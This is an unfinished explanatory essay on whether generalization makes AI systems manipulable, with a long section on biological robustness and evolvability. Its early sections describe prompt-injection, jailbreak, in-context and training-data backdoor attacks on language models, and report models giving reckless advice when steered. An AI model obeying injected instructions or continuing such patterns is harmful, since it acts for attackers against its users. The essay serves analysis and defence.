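# Does the ability to generalize make AI systems open to manipulation?

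## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, generalization means performing well on inputs or tasks that were not in the training data. Manipulation means steering a system, without authority, towards behaviour that its developer or user has ruled out. The two seem connected because a system can cope with a new situation only if new inputs change what it does, and an attacker needs only an input that changes what it does. Researchers have not settled whether engineers can build systems that generalize without being open to manipulation. The relevant research comes from machine learning, computer security and evolutionary biology.

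A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The text it receives is its prompt. If the prompt contains three faulty English sentences, each followed by a corrected version, and then a fourth faulty sentence, the model will usually supply the correction. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported this ability in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The ability was imperfect. When GPT-3 corrected a sentence about renting "a house cheap", it fixed the word order but also dropped the word "cheap". Yet the ability extended to words that cannot have been in the training text. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence containing "screeghed", a past tense that was not in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the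 task from the prompt, without any change to the model itself.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions about money, each followed by a reckless answer, and then asked it about other things. Across ten sets of examples, a second model, whose verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters, scored 30.6% of Gemini's answers as misaligned. The rate was 28.6% on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or the law. In a smaller run with a single set of examples, two examples were enough to raise the rate to about 40%. In response to a question from someone lonely after moving abroad, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

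When the researchers presented the same reckless answers as documents to consult, the rate fell to 0.6%. When they added an instruction to carry on in the style of the documents, it rose to 68% in a test on one set of examples. Harmless documents with that instruction produced no misaligned answers. So Gemini seems to have continued a pattern that the prompt set up, as GPT-3 did with the grammar exercise. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following would predict much of this. The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, though the last three got only a brief screening, with about 32 answers per condition. These three also learn from prompts, which is a first hint that a model might have the useful ability without the harmful one.

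### Generalization and steerability

Generalization covers at least three abilities. The most limited is handling new samples of a familiar kind, as when a program trained to tell cats from dogs correctly labels a new photograph taken with a similar camera in a similar living room. Statisticians model this by drawing the training and test items from the same probability distribution and measuring the expected error on a new draw.

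Handling new kinds of data is harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls data "out-of-distribution" if it comes from a different time, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment, than the training data. Photographs taken in fog would be out-of-distribution for a program trained on photographs taken on clear days.

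The most important ability for current systems is handling tasks that the prompt describes. Brown and colleagues distinguished prompts with only an instruction ("zero-shot"), with one worked example ("one-shot") and with several, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). They left open whether a model learns such a task afresh or recognises one it met in training. They suspected that this varies by task, since translation must come from training, while using an invented word looks more like new learning. *CL-bench* (2026) tests the demanding end of that range with 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge found only in the accompanying text. In February 2026, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of them, the highest score among the models tested.

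Steerability is the degree to which an input can change what a system does, regardless of who supplies the input. In-context learning is a very general form of steerability, since a few lines of text can make the same program work as a translator, a proofreader or a tutor.

### Steering and manipulation

Steering and manipulation differ in whether whoever gives an instruction has the authority to give it. A person planning a trip who types "recommend the Grand Hotel" into a travel assistant, perhaps to see the case for it, is steering the assistant, which is harmless. If the hotel hides the same words on its web page, and the assistant obeys them while preparing an impartial comparison for someone else, the hotel has manipulated it. The words and everything that happens inside the machine can be the same in both cases.

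AI companies now write this authority down. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names the "principals" whom its model Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, tells them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, because the policy against abuse is a default that users can set aside, but a user who asks for help with a bomb should not get it, because that is prohibited by a hard rule that neither users nor developers can lift. Manipulation can therefore come from a stranger with no authority or from a legitimate user who goes beyond what users may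 authorise.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early OpenAI rule that a model must treat any instructions inside web pages and files as information, not as something to follow. Writing this rule is easier than building a system that keeps it. A fixed model has the same odds of each response to two inputs that match character for character, so an instruction's authority can affect the response only if something in the input indicates it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the apparent source of text affected Grok 4.1 much more than Gemini. They asked Grok to continue a series of reckless financial answers. When those answers appeared in the conversation as Grok's own earlier replies, 35.2% of its new answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% when the same answers appeared as the output of a software tool. For Gemini, the figures were 52.4% and 44.8%.

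### How the systems work and how they go wrong

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a stored value called a weight, adds the products and passes on a result. GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. Together, the weights determine how the network responds to any input or, when the output involves chance, how likely each response is.

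Training sets the weights. A training program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This stage produces a base model with broad abilities, including some the developer does not want.

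Fine-tuning is a further round of training on selected material. The developer may supply good answers for the model to imitate, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. Models acquire much of their habit of refusing harmful requests at this stage, after they have developed their wider abilities. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target this habit to recover what the developer tried to curb.

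An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. It is one kind of crafted input, which an attacker finds by search or design, unlike an input spoiled by accident, such as by a smudged lens. The cases Vassilev and colleagues list include stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs and altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes.

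A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with requests it was trained to refuse. Its writer is usually the user, whom the model is supposed to obey in most matters.

In a prompt injection, a model obeys an instruction hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. The user may never see the instruction. Security specialists often use the term more broadly, for any untrusted text that overrides a trusted prompt, but here it has only the narrower sense. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

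### Where a change enters, and who picks it

All three of these attacks work through the input and leave the weights alone. An attacker can also tamper with the training data. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a few hundred malicious documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that lies dormant until a particular trigger appears. The training data need not look malicious. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), describes a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds. On unrelated subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, a model trained on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, each harmless alone, took on a Hitler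 persona. The abstract opens with "LLMs are useful because they generalize so well", and in both experiments that same capacity led the model to extend a narrow lesson much further than its examples went.

The remaining entry point is the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can alter them directly, usually by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.

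At each entry point, the risk depends heavily on whether the change is random or chosen. Suppose that one in a million small changes to an input produces a forbidden response. A user who makes such changes by accident will get that response about once in a million tries. An attacker who can search for the change needs to find it only once and can then use it every time. A system can therefore do very well on average over possible changes and still be easy to attack, because its tolerance of chosen changes depends on the worst case. For the same reason, a success rate measured on a fixed set of prompts, like the 30.6% for Gemini, is not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

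### The limit that is trivially true

A system f gives the response f(x) to an input x. If f ignores its input, f(x) is the same for every x, so nobody can manipulate the system, but it also cannot generalize. When there are k equally common right answers, a system that always gives one of them is right one time in k. If one user wants a sentence in French and another wants the same sentence in German, it fails at least one of them. A system therefore needs some sensitivity to its input to be useful.

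If two inputs x and x′ call for different answers, a system that gets both right must have f(x) ≠ f(x′). Generalization requires no more sensitivity to input than that. Resistance to manipulation concerns pairs of inputs that differ only in something that should not matter, such as a few altered pixels, a clever framing around a forbidden request, or a sentence planted by a stranger. The system must avoid the forbidden response to both inputs in such a pair. Because the two requirements apply to different pairs, they do not contradict each other. A pocket calculator meets both. It adds numbers that nobody has ever typed into it before, and no choice of digits within its range will make it add wrongly.

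But a calculator does one thing, and its designers could list exactly which differences in the input matter. Nobody can write such a list for open-ended language. A language model has to learn from a finite number of examples which differences should change its behaviour, and apply what it learned to attacks no one has thought of yet. This requires generalization, so better generalization could plausibly help the defender as well as the attacker. The question is whether a broadly capable system can respond only to the differences that should matter.

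### Three claims of inseparability

The necessity claim is that every broad generalizer can be manipulated. A single system that handles a wide range of new tasks would refute it, if there were a proof that no input within stated limits makes the system produce a forbidden response. A failed search for attacks would be weaker evidence against the claim, because a better search might find one. Successful attacks on existing systems do not prove the claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. This result is consistent with the claim, but it would also be expected if a broad generalizer that resists manipulation were possible and nobody had built one yet.

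The trend claim is that models that generalize more broadly are easier to manipulate. It would be false if, across a series of increasingly general models, attackers making the same effort succeeded no more often. A fair test would hold safeguards constant, because developers may protect their most capable models most heavily. For some kinds of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and a difference that large could easily outweigh any effect of generality.

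Another claim is that making a system less manipulable makes it less general. A safeguard would count against this claim if it held up against attackers who know about it and adapt, without hurting performance on unfamiliar tasks or causing refusals of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues provide limited evidence of this kind. Prompts designed to make Gemini continue reckless advice succeeded in 40% to 56% of cases, but in none of the 105 cases in each condition when a system message (a higher-priority instruction from whoever runs the application) marked the material as untrusted. In a separate check with such messages, the model still found a code hidden in the marked material all 64 times. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and looking up a code is very different from learning a new task.

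Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Every system might have some weakness, but broader systems might have fewer. The necessity claim would then be true, but the trend would be the opposite of the one claimed. Generalizing might also make systems easier to manipulate, but by too little to matter.

Biologists have long studied a similar conflict. Organisms must withstand most mutations (robustness), but some mutations must be able to produce new heritable forms (evolvability), or a lineage could not adapt. The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner found conditions under which robustness promotes new forms, so biology is a good place to look for ways that two seemingly opposed properties can coexist.

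## How organisms resist mutations and still produce novelty

A genotype is the hereditary sequence of an organism or molecule, and a phenotype is the form or function that the sequence produces. Mutations constantly change genotypes, but phenotypes often stay the same. *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality* (Wagner, 2005) gives examples from molecules to whole organisms. Proteins tolerate thousands of different changes to their building blocks, cells can survive the loss of important chemical reactions, and embryos with radical genetic changes can develop into essentially unchanged adults.

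Biologists call a mutation neutral if it leaves the phenotype unchanged, and a system is more robust when a larger share of its mutations are neutral. Living things are highly robust and have kept evolving new features, even though robustness seems to leave fewer mutations for evolvability, the capacity to produce new phenotypes. If the number of neutral mutations in every 100 rises from 90 to 99, the number that can produce something new falls from ten to one, so by this reasoning the most robust lineages should adapt worst.

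Wagner suggested that a mutation can be neutral when it happens, so that natural selection does not act on it, and still matter later. In one RNA molecule he discusses, replacing a C with a G at one position leaves the folded shape unchanged but alters the effect of a later mutation elsewhere in the molecule. It also changes which other positions can mutate harmlessly. How much such mutations help produce new phenotypes depends on how the genotypes that share a phenotype are arranged relative to one another.

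### Neutral networks in RNA

The idea of a network of equivalent genotypes goes back to an argument about proteins, which *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) recounts. Salisbury pointed out that there are vastly more possible proteins than have ever existed on Earth, and concluded that mutation had almost no chance of finding one that works. John Maynard Smith replied in 1970 that working proteins might form a connected network, so that evolution could move from one to the next without passing through a useless one. He compared this to a game in which players turn WORD into GENE one letter at a time, through WORE, GORE and GONE, and every step has to be a real word.

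Much of the later work uses RNA, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide (A, U, G and C). Schuster and Fontana, in *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, chose it because a single molecule has both a genotype and a phenotype. The genotype is the sequence, which enzymes can copy. The phenotype is the secondary structure, the pattern of paired stretches and loops that forms as the chain folds back on itself, with A pairing with U and G with C. This structure counts as the phenotype because it affects what the molecule can do. Programs can predict the lowest-energy structure from the sequence alone, so researchers can examine millions of sequences without a laboratory.

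Many sequences fold into the same structure. Each extra nucleotide multiplies the number of possible sequences by four but the number of structures by only about 1.8. Two sequences are neighbours if they differ at exactly one position, and a neutral network is a set of sequences that have the same structure and that single mutations connect. (Neutral networks have nothing to do with neural networks.)

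Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1994), in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, found that a few RNA structures are very common and many are rare. The sequences that share a common structure form networks that extend across the whole space of possible sequences, so a molecule can change almost all of its nucleotides, one at a time, and keep its shape throughout. They also found that any sequence can reach every common structure through far fewer mutations than the chain has nucleotides.

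Schuster and Fontana describe evolution as a game on two boards. The player moves a piece on the genotype board, but the score depends on where a second piece lands on the phenotype board. A neutral move doesn't change the score, but it changes which moves are available next. Without neutral moves, the player would get stuck as soon as every available move lowered the score.

The networks do have gaps, because a C–G pair cannot turn into a G–C pair through single mutations without breaking on the way. *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2016) explains that this splits the sequences for a stretch of n pairs into about 2ⁿ separate networks. A population that changes by one nucleotide at a time can explore only the network it starts on.

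### Robustness of a sequence and of a structure

Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, argued that the paradox comes from failing to distinguish two levels, the single sequence and the structure that many sequences share. He defined robustness and evolvability separately for each. He worked with RNA sequences of 30 nucleotides, each of which has 90 neighbours because each of its 30 positions can change to any of three other nucleotides.

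| | Robustness | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype (one sequence) | How many of its 90 neighbours have the same structure | How many different new structures occur among its 90 neighbours |
| Phenotype (one structure) | The average of that number over all sequences with the structure | How many different new structures occur among the neighbours of all those sequences together |

Single sequences that are more robust do tend to be less evolvable. Across 75,000 sequences, each with a different structure, the rank correlation between robustness and evolvability was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the more robust of any two sequences was always the less evolvable. The correlation barely changed when Wagner controlled for how common each structure was.

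For structures, the correlation was positive, at +0.55 across 25,000 structures with 100 sampled sequences each. This result is less direct because he could not count everything that borders a structure. Even one that turns up once in a million random sequences belongs to about a trillion sequences of this length. Instead, he multiplied the number of different new structures near the 100 sampled sequences by the structure's frequency. Frequency itself rises with robustness (the correlation is 0.64), so the multiplication builds in some of the positive result. But *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure* reports the same two opposite correlations for sequences of 12 nucleotides. There are only about 16.8 million of those, few enough for a computer to go through them all.

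A robust structure borders more new structures, even though each of its sequences borders fewer, because its network of sequences is so much larger. In Wagner's sample, the most common structure was about 1,600 times as frequent as the rarest, while robustness varied only by a factor of 37. Each sequence in a large network therefore has a few less new neighbours than one in a small network, but the large network contains far more sequences.

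This would achieve little if all the sequences on a network bordered the same few structures. Wagner checked by counting the distinct new structures near the 100 sampled sequences and dividing by the sum of the counts for each sequence. The ratio would be 0.01 if every sequence had the same new structures around it and 1 if no two sequences shared any. The median was 0.6, so most of the new structures near one sequence are not near the others.

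No real population occupies a whole network, so he also simulated evolution. Each population started as 500 identical sequences, with either a common, robust structure or one about a thousand times rarer. In each generation every sequence mutated once, and copies of the survivors replaced any mutant that had lost the structure. After ten generations, the populations with the robust structure had on average 2,118 different new structures within one mutation, compared with 874 for the others. Fewer mutants died in the robust populations, so those populations had built up a more varied set of sequences. A thousandfold difference in network size gave a little more than a twofold advantage over this short period. In a wider test with 4,000 structures, a structure's frequency correlated modestly, at 0.27, with access to new structures.

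Robustness widens the choice of next steps, but it didn't help sequences find a particular distant structure. When Wagner let sequences wander at random towards a target structure, the robustness of the starting sequence had almost no effect on how long they took (a correlation of 0.01). The typical walk passed through 63 other structures, so the properties of the starting point soon stopped mattering. Only how common the target was made a moderate difference.

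### When robustness speeds up adaptation

A robust population can reach more new phenotypes but does not necessarily adapt faster, because its mutations produce them less often. *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) uses a model to determine which effect is stronger. The model leaves out the detailed layout of neutral networks and keeps three quantities: q, the probability that a mutation is neutral, which measures robustness; K, the number of other phenotypes that one genotype can reach by a single mutation; and P, the number of other phenotypes that exist.

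A non-neutral mutation changes the phenotype to one of the K within reach. These K are drawn at random from the P phenotypes, and every neutral mutation draws a new set. At first all the alternatives are lethal. Then the environment changes, one of them becomes the fittest phenotype, and the model gives the average time until a mutation produces it.

If K equals P, every genotype can reach every phenotype, so neutral mutations give access to no new ones. More robustness then always slows adaptation, as the simple argument implies. If K is smaller than P, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness.

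An individual is adaptable if the needed phenotype is among the K it can reach. As robustness rises, neutral mutations create adaptable individuals faster, at a rate proportional to qK/P, but each adaptable individual produces the needed phenotype more slowly, at a rate proportional to (1 − q)/K. When q is close to zero, the population hardly varies and may contain no adaptable individuals. When q is close to one, adaptable individuals are plentiful, but almost none of their mutations change the phenotype. The smaller K is relative to P, the rarer adaptable individuals are, and the higher the best value of q.

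In one case that Draghi and colleagues simulated, K = 5 and P = 100, so a single genotype has a 5% chance of bordering the needed phenotype. The chance that at least one of 20 independent genotypes borders it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 60 genotypes, the chance is 95%.

Diversity does not make the average mutation any more useful. One genotype in 20 is adaptable, and a fifth of its non-neutral mutations hit the target, so 1% of non-neutral mutations across all genotypes do, the same as when K is 100. In general, the share of all mutations that hit the target is (1 − q)/P, which robustness can only lower. But diversity spreads the chance of adapting more evenly across populations. If every member of a population had the same genotype, 19 such populations in 20 would have no chance of adapting until a neutral mutation made the target reachable, while the twentieth would have 20 times the average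 chance. The long waits in those 19 would make up most of the average time to adapt. A varied population mostly avoids such waits, and up to a point this benefit outweighs the useful mutations lost to robustness.

Draghi and colleagues estimated that an RNA sequence of 40 nucleotides can reach about 19 other structures by one mutation, out of more than 60,000. If all structures were equally likely to turn up, a population would need more than 2,000 independent genotypes for an even chance that at least one was a single mutation away from a given structure. Because some structures are more common than others, the common ones turn up much sooner than this and the rare ones much later. Greenbury and colleagues point to a consequence called the "arrival of the frequent", in which a common phenotype can take over a population even though a fitter, rarer one exists, because the rarer one does not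 appear in time for selection to favour it.

The genotypes in a real population are also not independent. Draghi and colleagues estimated that one neutral mutation replaces only about 30% of the phenotypes an RNA sequence can reach. If each mutation replaced a random 30%, about 8% of the original set would remain after seven mutations. Neighbours on a network can therefore reach many of the same phenotypes, but a lineage can soon have access to a mostly different set. The hump-shaped relationship held when the model allowed for this overlap, when robustness varied across the network, when K depended on q, and when the alternative phenotypes were harmful instead of lethal. It also appeared in simulated populations of RNA, whose behaviour the model predicted accurately.

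In larger populations, or with more frequent mutations, this benefit weakened, and the relationship between robustness and the speed of adaptation came closer to the simple one, in which robustness only slows adaptation. Presumably such populations vary enough to contain adaptable individuals even when few mutations are neutral.

Laboratory results fit the idea that robustness can help organisms evolve new traits, but they don't yet show how the effect varies across the full range of robustness. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which researchers evolved a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection, then selected for a different colour. The strongly selected proteins folded more reliably, were more robust to mutations and evolved the new colour more quickly. *On the networked architecture of genotype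 spaces* (Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues, 2018) describes a natural example in influenza, whose genotypes diversify before the virus acquires a change that lets it escape people's immunity. But if an intermediate level of robustness is best, comparing one robust strain with one fragile strain could show a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on how robust each strain is. Draghi and colleagues therefore called for experiments across a broad range of robustness.

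### The paradox restored?

Wagner subtitled his 2007 paper "a paradox resolved". Mayer and Hansen (2017) responded with *Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored*. They randomly generated large numbers of genotype–phenotype maps, which are rules that assign a phenotype to each genotype, using simple on–off values for both. Within a map, more robust phenotypes tended to be more evolvable, as Wagner had found. But across maps, those with higher average robustness had lower average evolvability.

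They interpret a map as a character, such as flower colour, and its phenotypes as the character's possible states, such as red or white. If they are right, a robust state of a character may have more new states around it, but a character whose states are all robust will be harder to change than one whose states are all fragile. They also argue that the two properties tend to conflict when phenotypes can be ranked or measured, as body size can, rather than only classed as the same or different. They conclude that Wagner's positive relationship depends on "strict and somewhat unrealistic biological assumptions".

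*Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability* (Wei and Zhang, 2017) explains why robustness and evolvability are positively correlated within random maps. Suppose a map has G genotypes, of which g have a certain phenotype, and each genotype has m neighbours. If the phenotypes are scattered at random, a neighbour has the same phenotype with probability g/G, so robustness is about g/G. Together the g genotypes have about mg neighbours, and a larger set of neighbours will include more of the other phenotypes. Robustness and evolvability therefore both rise with g. The correlation that Wagner found follows from counting, so finding it in another organism or molecule does not indicate a special biological arrangement.

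Real maps differ from random ones in other ways. Wei and Zhang studied short DNA sequences in mice and yeast, treating the protein that attaches to each sequence and helps control a gene as the phenotype. They then shuffled the map by assigning sequences to proteins at random, keeping the number of sequences for each protein the same. For most of the proteins, the real map had higher robustness and lower evolvability than the shuffled one. This looks like the conflict between robustness and evolvability that Mayer and Hansen found when comparing maps.

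However, the measure of evolvability counts every phenotype that borders any sequence with the original phenotype, even if a population could not reach that sequence. The largest connected network contained on average 81% of a protein's binding sequences in the real mouse map, but only 1.2% in the shuffled map. Although the shuffled map has more bordering phenotypes, a population that can take only neutral steps would be confined to a tiny fragment of the sequences and would never come near most of those phenotypes.

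Greenbury and colleagues had already measured how large this difference can be. They compared models of RNA and protein folding with random maps, which kept the number of genotypes per phenotype but scattered the genotypes at random. In a random map, the chance that a neighbour has the same phenotype equals that phenotype's frequency. Large networks form only if a genotype has, on average, at least about one neutral neighbour. An RNA sequence of 55 nucleotides has 165 neighbours, so this requires a robustness of about 0.006. The average structure has a frequency of about one in ten trillion, so a random map would leave practically every sequence isolated. In the folding model, however, the average robustness is about 0.14, or some 23 neutral neighbours per sequence.

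Maynard Smith's word game has the same property. Fewer than 1% of four-letter strings are English words, so a random string would have about one word among its 100 neighbours. A real word has about 11, because words are constructed in similar ways, often with a vowel in second place, and changing a letter usually leaves most of that construction intact. In the folding models, the physics of folding plays the role of spelling. Greenbury and colleagues stress that natural selection need not have produced this robustness, because it is a property of the map itself.

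The same kind of order also makes new structures harder to find. If a sequence has one neighbour with a certain structure, it is likely to have several, which leaves other sequences with none. For two common structures of 20-nucleotide RNA, a sequence with one had a 0.12 chance of having a neighbour with the other, compared with 0.20 if the structures had been spread evenly. Adjacent sequences on a network also have neighbours with similar sets of structures, so a drifting population finds new ones more slowly. However, sequences that fold properly have fewer useless, unfolded neighbours than chance would predict.

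These results answer the part of the objection that rests on random maps. Such maps lack the connected networks on which Wagner's argument depends, so they are a poor guide to what an evolving population can reach. The results don't answer the point about measured traits. A species whose body size hardly responds to mutation will be slow to evolve a larger body, whatever its neutral networks look like. Wagner had accepted in 2005 that robustness reduces the heritable variation on which selection can act, and had argued only that it helps organisms acquire new functions. Syrowatka's thesis, *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, which includes the 2017 paper, concludes that the relationship between robustness and evolvability depends on the mechanisms that shape the map, which both camps could probably accept.

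### What genotype–phenotype maps have in common

Other maps seem to behave like RNA's. Aguirre and colleagues list properties that recur in most of the neutral networks in the literature, including those in models of proteins, gene regulation and metabolism. A few phenotypes account for most genotypes. The networks of common phenotypes extend across the whole space of genotypes, and most of these phenotypes are one mutation away from each other. Robust genotypes tend to neighbour other robust genotypes.

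They also report that average robustness grows with the logarithm of the size of the network, which largely explains Wagner's result. Making a network ten times larger adds roughly the same amount of robustness whether it grows from a thousand genotypes to ten thousand or from a billion to ten billion, so robustness increases much more slowly than the number of genotypes.

The pattern even appears in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a short list of numerical "genes". *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found that single mutations could turn the more robust figures into more alternatives. The explanation is that some positions in the genotype do not affect a given figure, so they can change freely. As these changes build up, they alter what a later mutation will do. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained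 and unconstrained parts* attributes the properties shared by many genotype-phenotype maps to this division between constrained and unconstrained positions. A phenotype that constrains few positions is both common and robust because the rest can vary without changing it.

In *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*, Martin (2026) studied maps in which each genotype produces several phenotypes with different probabilities, much as an RNA molecule switches between several shapes. She scored each phenotype by summing random contributions from each position in the genotype, and let the best-scoring phenotypes dominate. This simple model was enough to reproduce the skewed frequencies, the clustering of similar genotypes and, for suitable settings, the positive relationship between the robustness and evolvability of phenotypes.

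Robustness does not always increase evolvability. In a model of protein folding that Martin examined, every phenotype already had close to the greatest possible evolvability, so robustness did not increase it. She describes the general trend only as "non-negative". Manrubia and colleagues mention versions of a similar model in which most genotypes produce nothing functional and the neutral networks are small and mostly disconnected. Evolution has great difficulty finding anything new in these versions, but the difficulty disappears in models that add further levels, such as the interactions of proteins with one another and with genes.

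### What a single genotype cannot have

A single genotype still faces a conflict between resisting mutations and producing novelty. A neighbour with the same phenotype cannot also have a new one, so the number of new phenotypes within one mutation is at most the number of non-neutral neighbours. For an RNA sequence of 30 nucleotides, which has 90 neighbours, that limit is 90 × (1 − r), where r is the sequence's robustness, the share of its neighbours that are neutral. At most 18 new structures are within reach at a robustness of 0.8, and at most nine at 0.9. Martin showed that the limit still holds when each sequence folds into several structures with different probabilities.

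Robustness to mutations and the ability to produce novelty coexist only across many genotypes, which can exist at the same time or follow one another. Wagner tested the second possibility with populations of ten sequences and a low mutation rate, so that most of the time all ten were identical and the population could produce only the new structures that mutations of a single sequence allow. Over 10,000 generations, the populations with more common, more robust structures still tended to find more new structures, because fewer of their mutations were fatal and they moved along the network faster. A genotype that has to stay exactly as it is gets no such benefit, because its own mutations cannot reach the new structures that border other sequences on its network.

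A single genotype can, however, make a particular useful change more likely. In an experiment described in the 2026 review, Barnett and colleagues forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch back and forth between two ways of life. In one lineage, a regulatory gene evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch. This let the lineage switch faster while making only that spot in the genome less robust to mutation. Modularity, the division of an organism into parts that interact only weakly, can confine change in a similar way.

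## How modular organisms adapt and how parasites exploit them

A change that improves one part of an organism can damage others. Suppose that a mutation improves a bird's beak but has a one in five chance of harming each of ten other parts. Only about 11% of such mutations (0.8¹⁰) would leave all ten unharmed. In a more modular bird, whose parts depend less on one another, each chance might be one in a hundred, and about 90% of the mutations would leave all ten unharmed. Modularity therefore makes usable improvements more common, even if it doesn't make mutations that improve the beak more common.

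The cell biologists Kirschner and Gerhart (1998) described in *Evolvability* how organisms keep their parts loosely connected. In what they call weak linkage, a signal triggers a response that the receiving cell has already prepared, so the signal needs to carry hardly any information. The chemical acetylcholine, for example, makes arm muscles contract but slows the heart, because each tissue has its own prepared response. Evolution can therefore connect an old signal to a new response without changing either.

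It is less obvious why natural selection would favour modular organisms, since a tangled network can work just as well. Kashtan and Alon (2005) offered an explanation in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four inputs. One task was to detect whether the first two inputs differed from each other and the last two did too. Another was to detect whether either pair differed. Circuits that evolved for a single task usually solved it with a tangle of connections. When the two tasks alternated every 20 generations, the circuits developed a separate part for each pair and a third part that combined the results. After a switch, only the third part had to change, so the circuits adapted within a few generations.

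Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that modularity can evolve even when the task stays the same. Their simulated networks received eight pixels as input and had to tell whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. When selection rewarded only correct answers, the networks were not modular. When it also penalised connections, many networks divided into a left part and a right part. They also solved the task more reliably and adapted faster to new ones. Extra connections are a disadvantage in real brains too, because nerve fibres take up space and use energy. These simulations show which pressures can produce modularity, but not which of them shaped real organisms.

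### Shared interfaces

Parts that evolve separately still have to exchange materials and signals. Many do so through a shared interface, a common format that connects many inputs to many functions. Biologists call this structure a bow-tie, because a wide range of inputs narrows to a few intermediates (the "knot" or "waist") and then widens again. *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (Friedlander, Mayo et al., 2015) gives many examples. Cells break down many different nutrients into 12 small molecules and build everything they contain from those. In mammals, fewer than ten signalling pathways connect hundreds of possible signals to thousands of genes.

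A bow-tie makes it easy to add a new input or output. Connecting each of 100 inputs directly to each of 100 outputs takes 10,000 converters, but connecting them all through one intermediate takes 200. An organism that evolves a way to turn a new sugar into one of the 12 molecules can immediately use that sugar to make everything it already makes from that molecule.

Friedlander and colleagues simulated how such structures might evolve in networks with several layers. Selection favoured networks whose outputs depended on the inputs in a way prescribed by a matrix, or table of numbers. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent quantities that the outputs depend on. If three outputs are all multiples of the same weighted sum of three inputs, the rank is one, and a single node in the middle can carry all the information needed to compute the outputs.

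Bow-ties evolved when the rank was lower than the number of inputs and each mutation multiplied a connection's strength by a random number. The width of the waist then equalled the rank. No bow-tie appeared when the rank was as high as possible. When mutations added a random number to a connection's strength, the middle layers sometimes narrowed, but mostly not as far as the rank allowed. Multiplication tends to leave a weak connection weak, so unneeded connections fade, much as they do when selection penalises them.

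Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, describe shared interfaces as "constraints that deconstrain", because strict rules about how parts connect leave the parts free to vary. They compare this to clothing. Someone who owns 100 garments, ten of each of ten types, can put together ten billion outfits with one of each type. A new coat works with all the hats and boots because the same rules about what goes where apply to every garment.

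In a 2004 paper, Csete and Doyle argued that the common currencies that make cells robust are also easy for parasites to hijack. In their 2011 paper, they call this the greatest fragility of such structures. Viruses use the cell's machinery for making proteins, predators use the building blocks they share with their prey, and addictive drugs act on the brain's dopamine system, which many kinds of reward share. Csete and Doyle support the ranking with these examples but do not compare how much harm each kind of weakness causes.

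A shared interface can also fail by accident, but protections against accidents do little to prevent hijacking. Spare copies and repair keep a cell's protein machinery working when something damages it, but a virus needs that machinery too, so the repairs may even help it. Mutations damage a genome by chance, whereas natural selection among parasites preserves whatever changes get past a host's defences. The robustness that comes from neutral networks therefore provides no general protection against parasites.

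### Bacteria with a different genetic code

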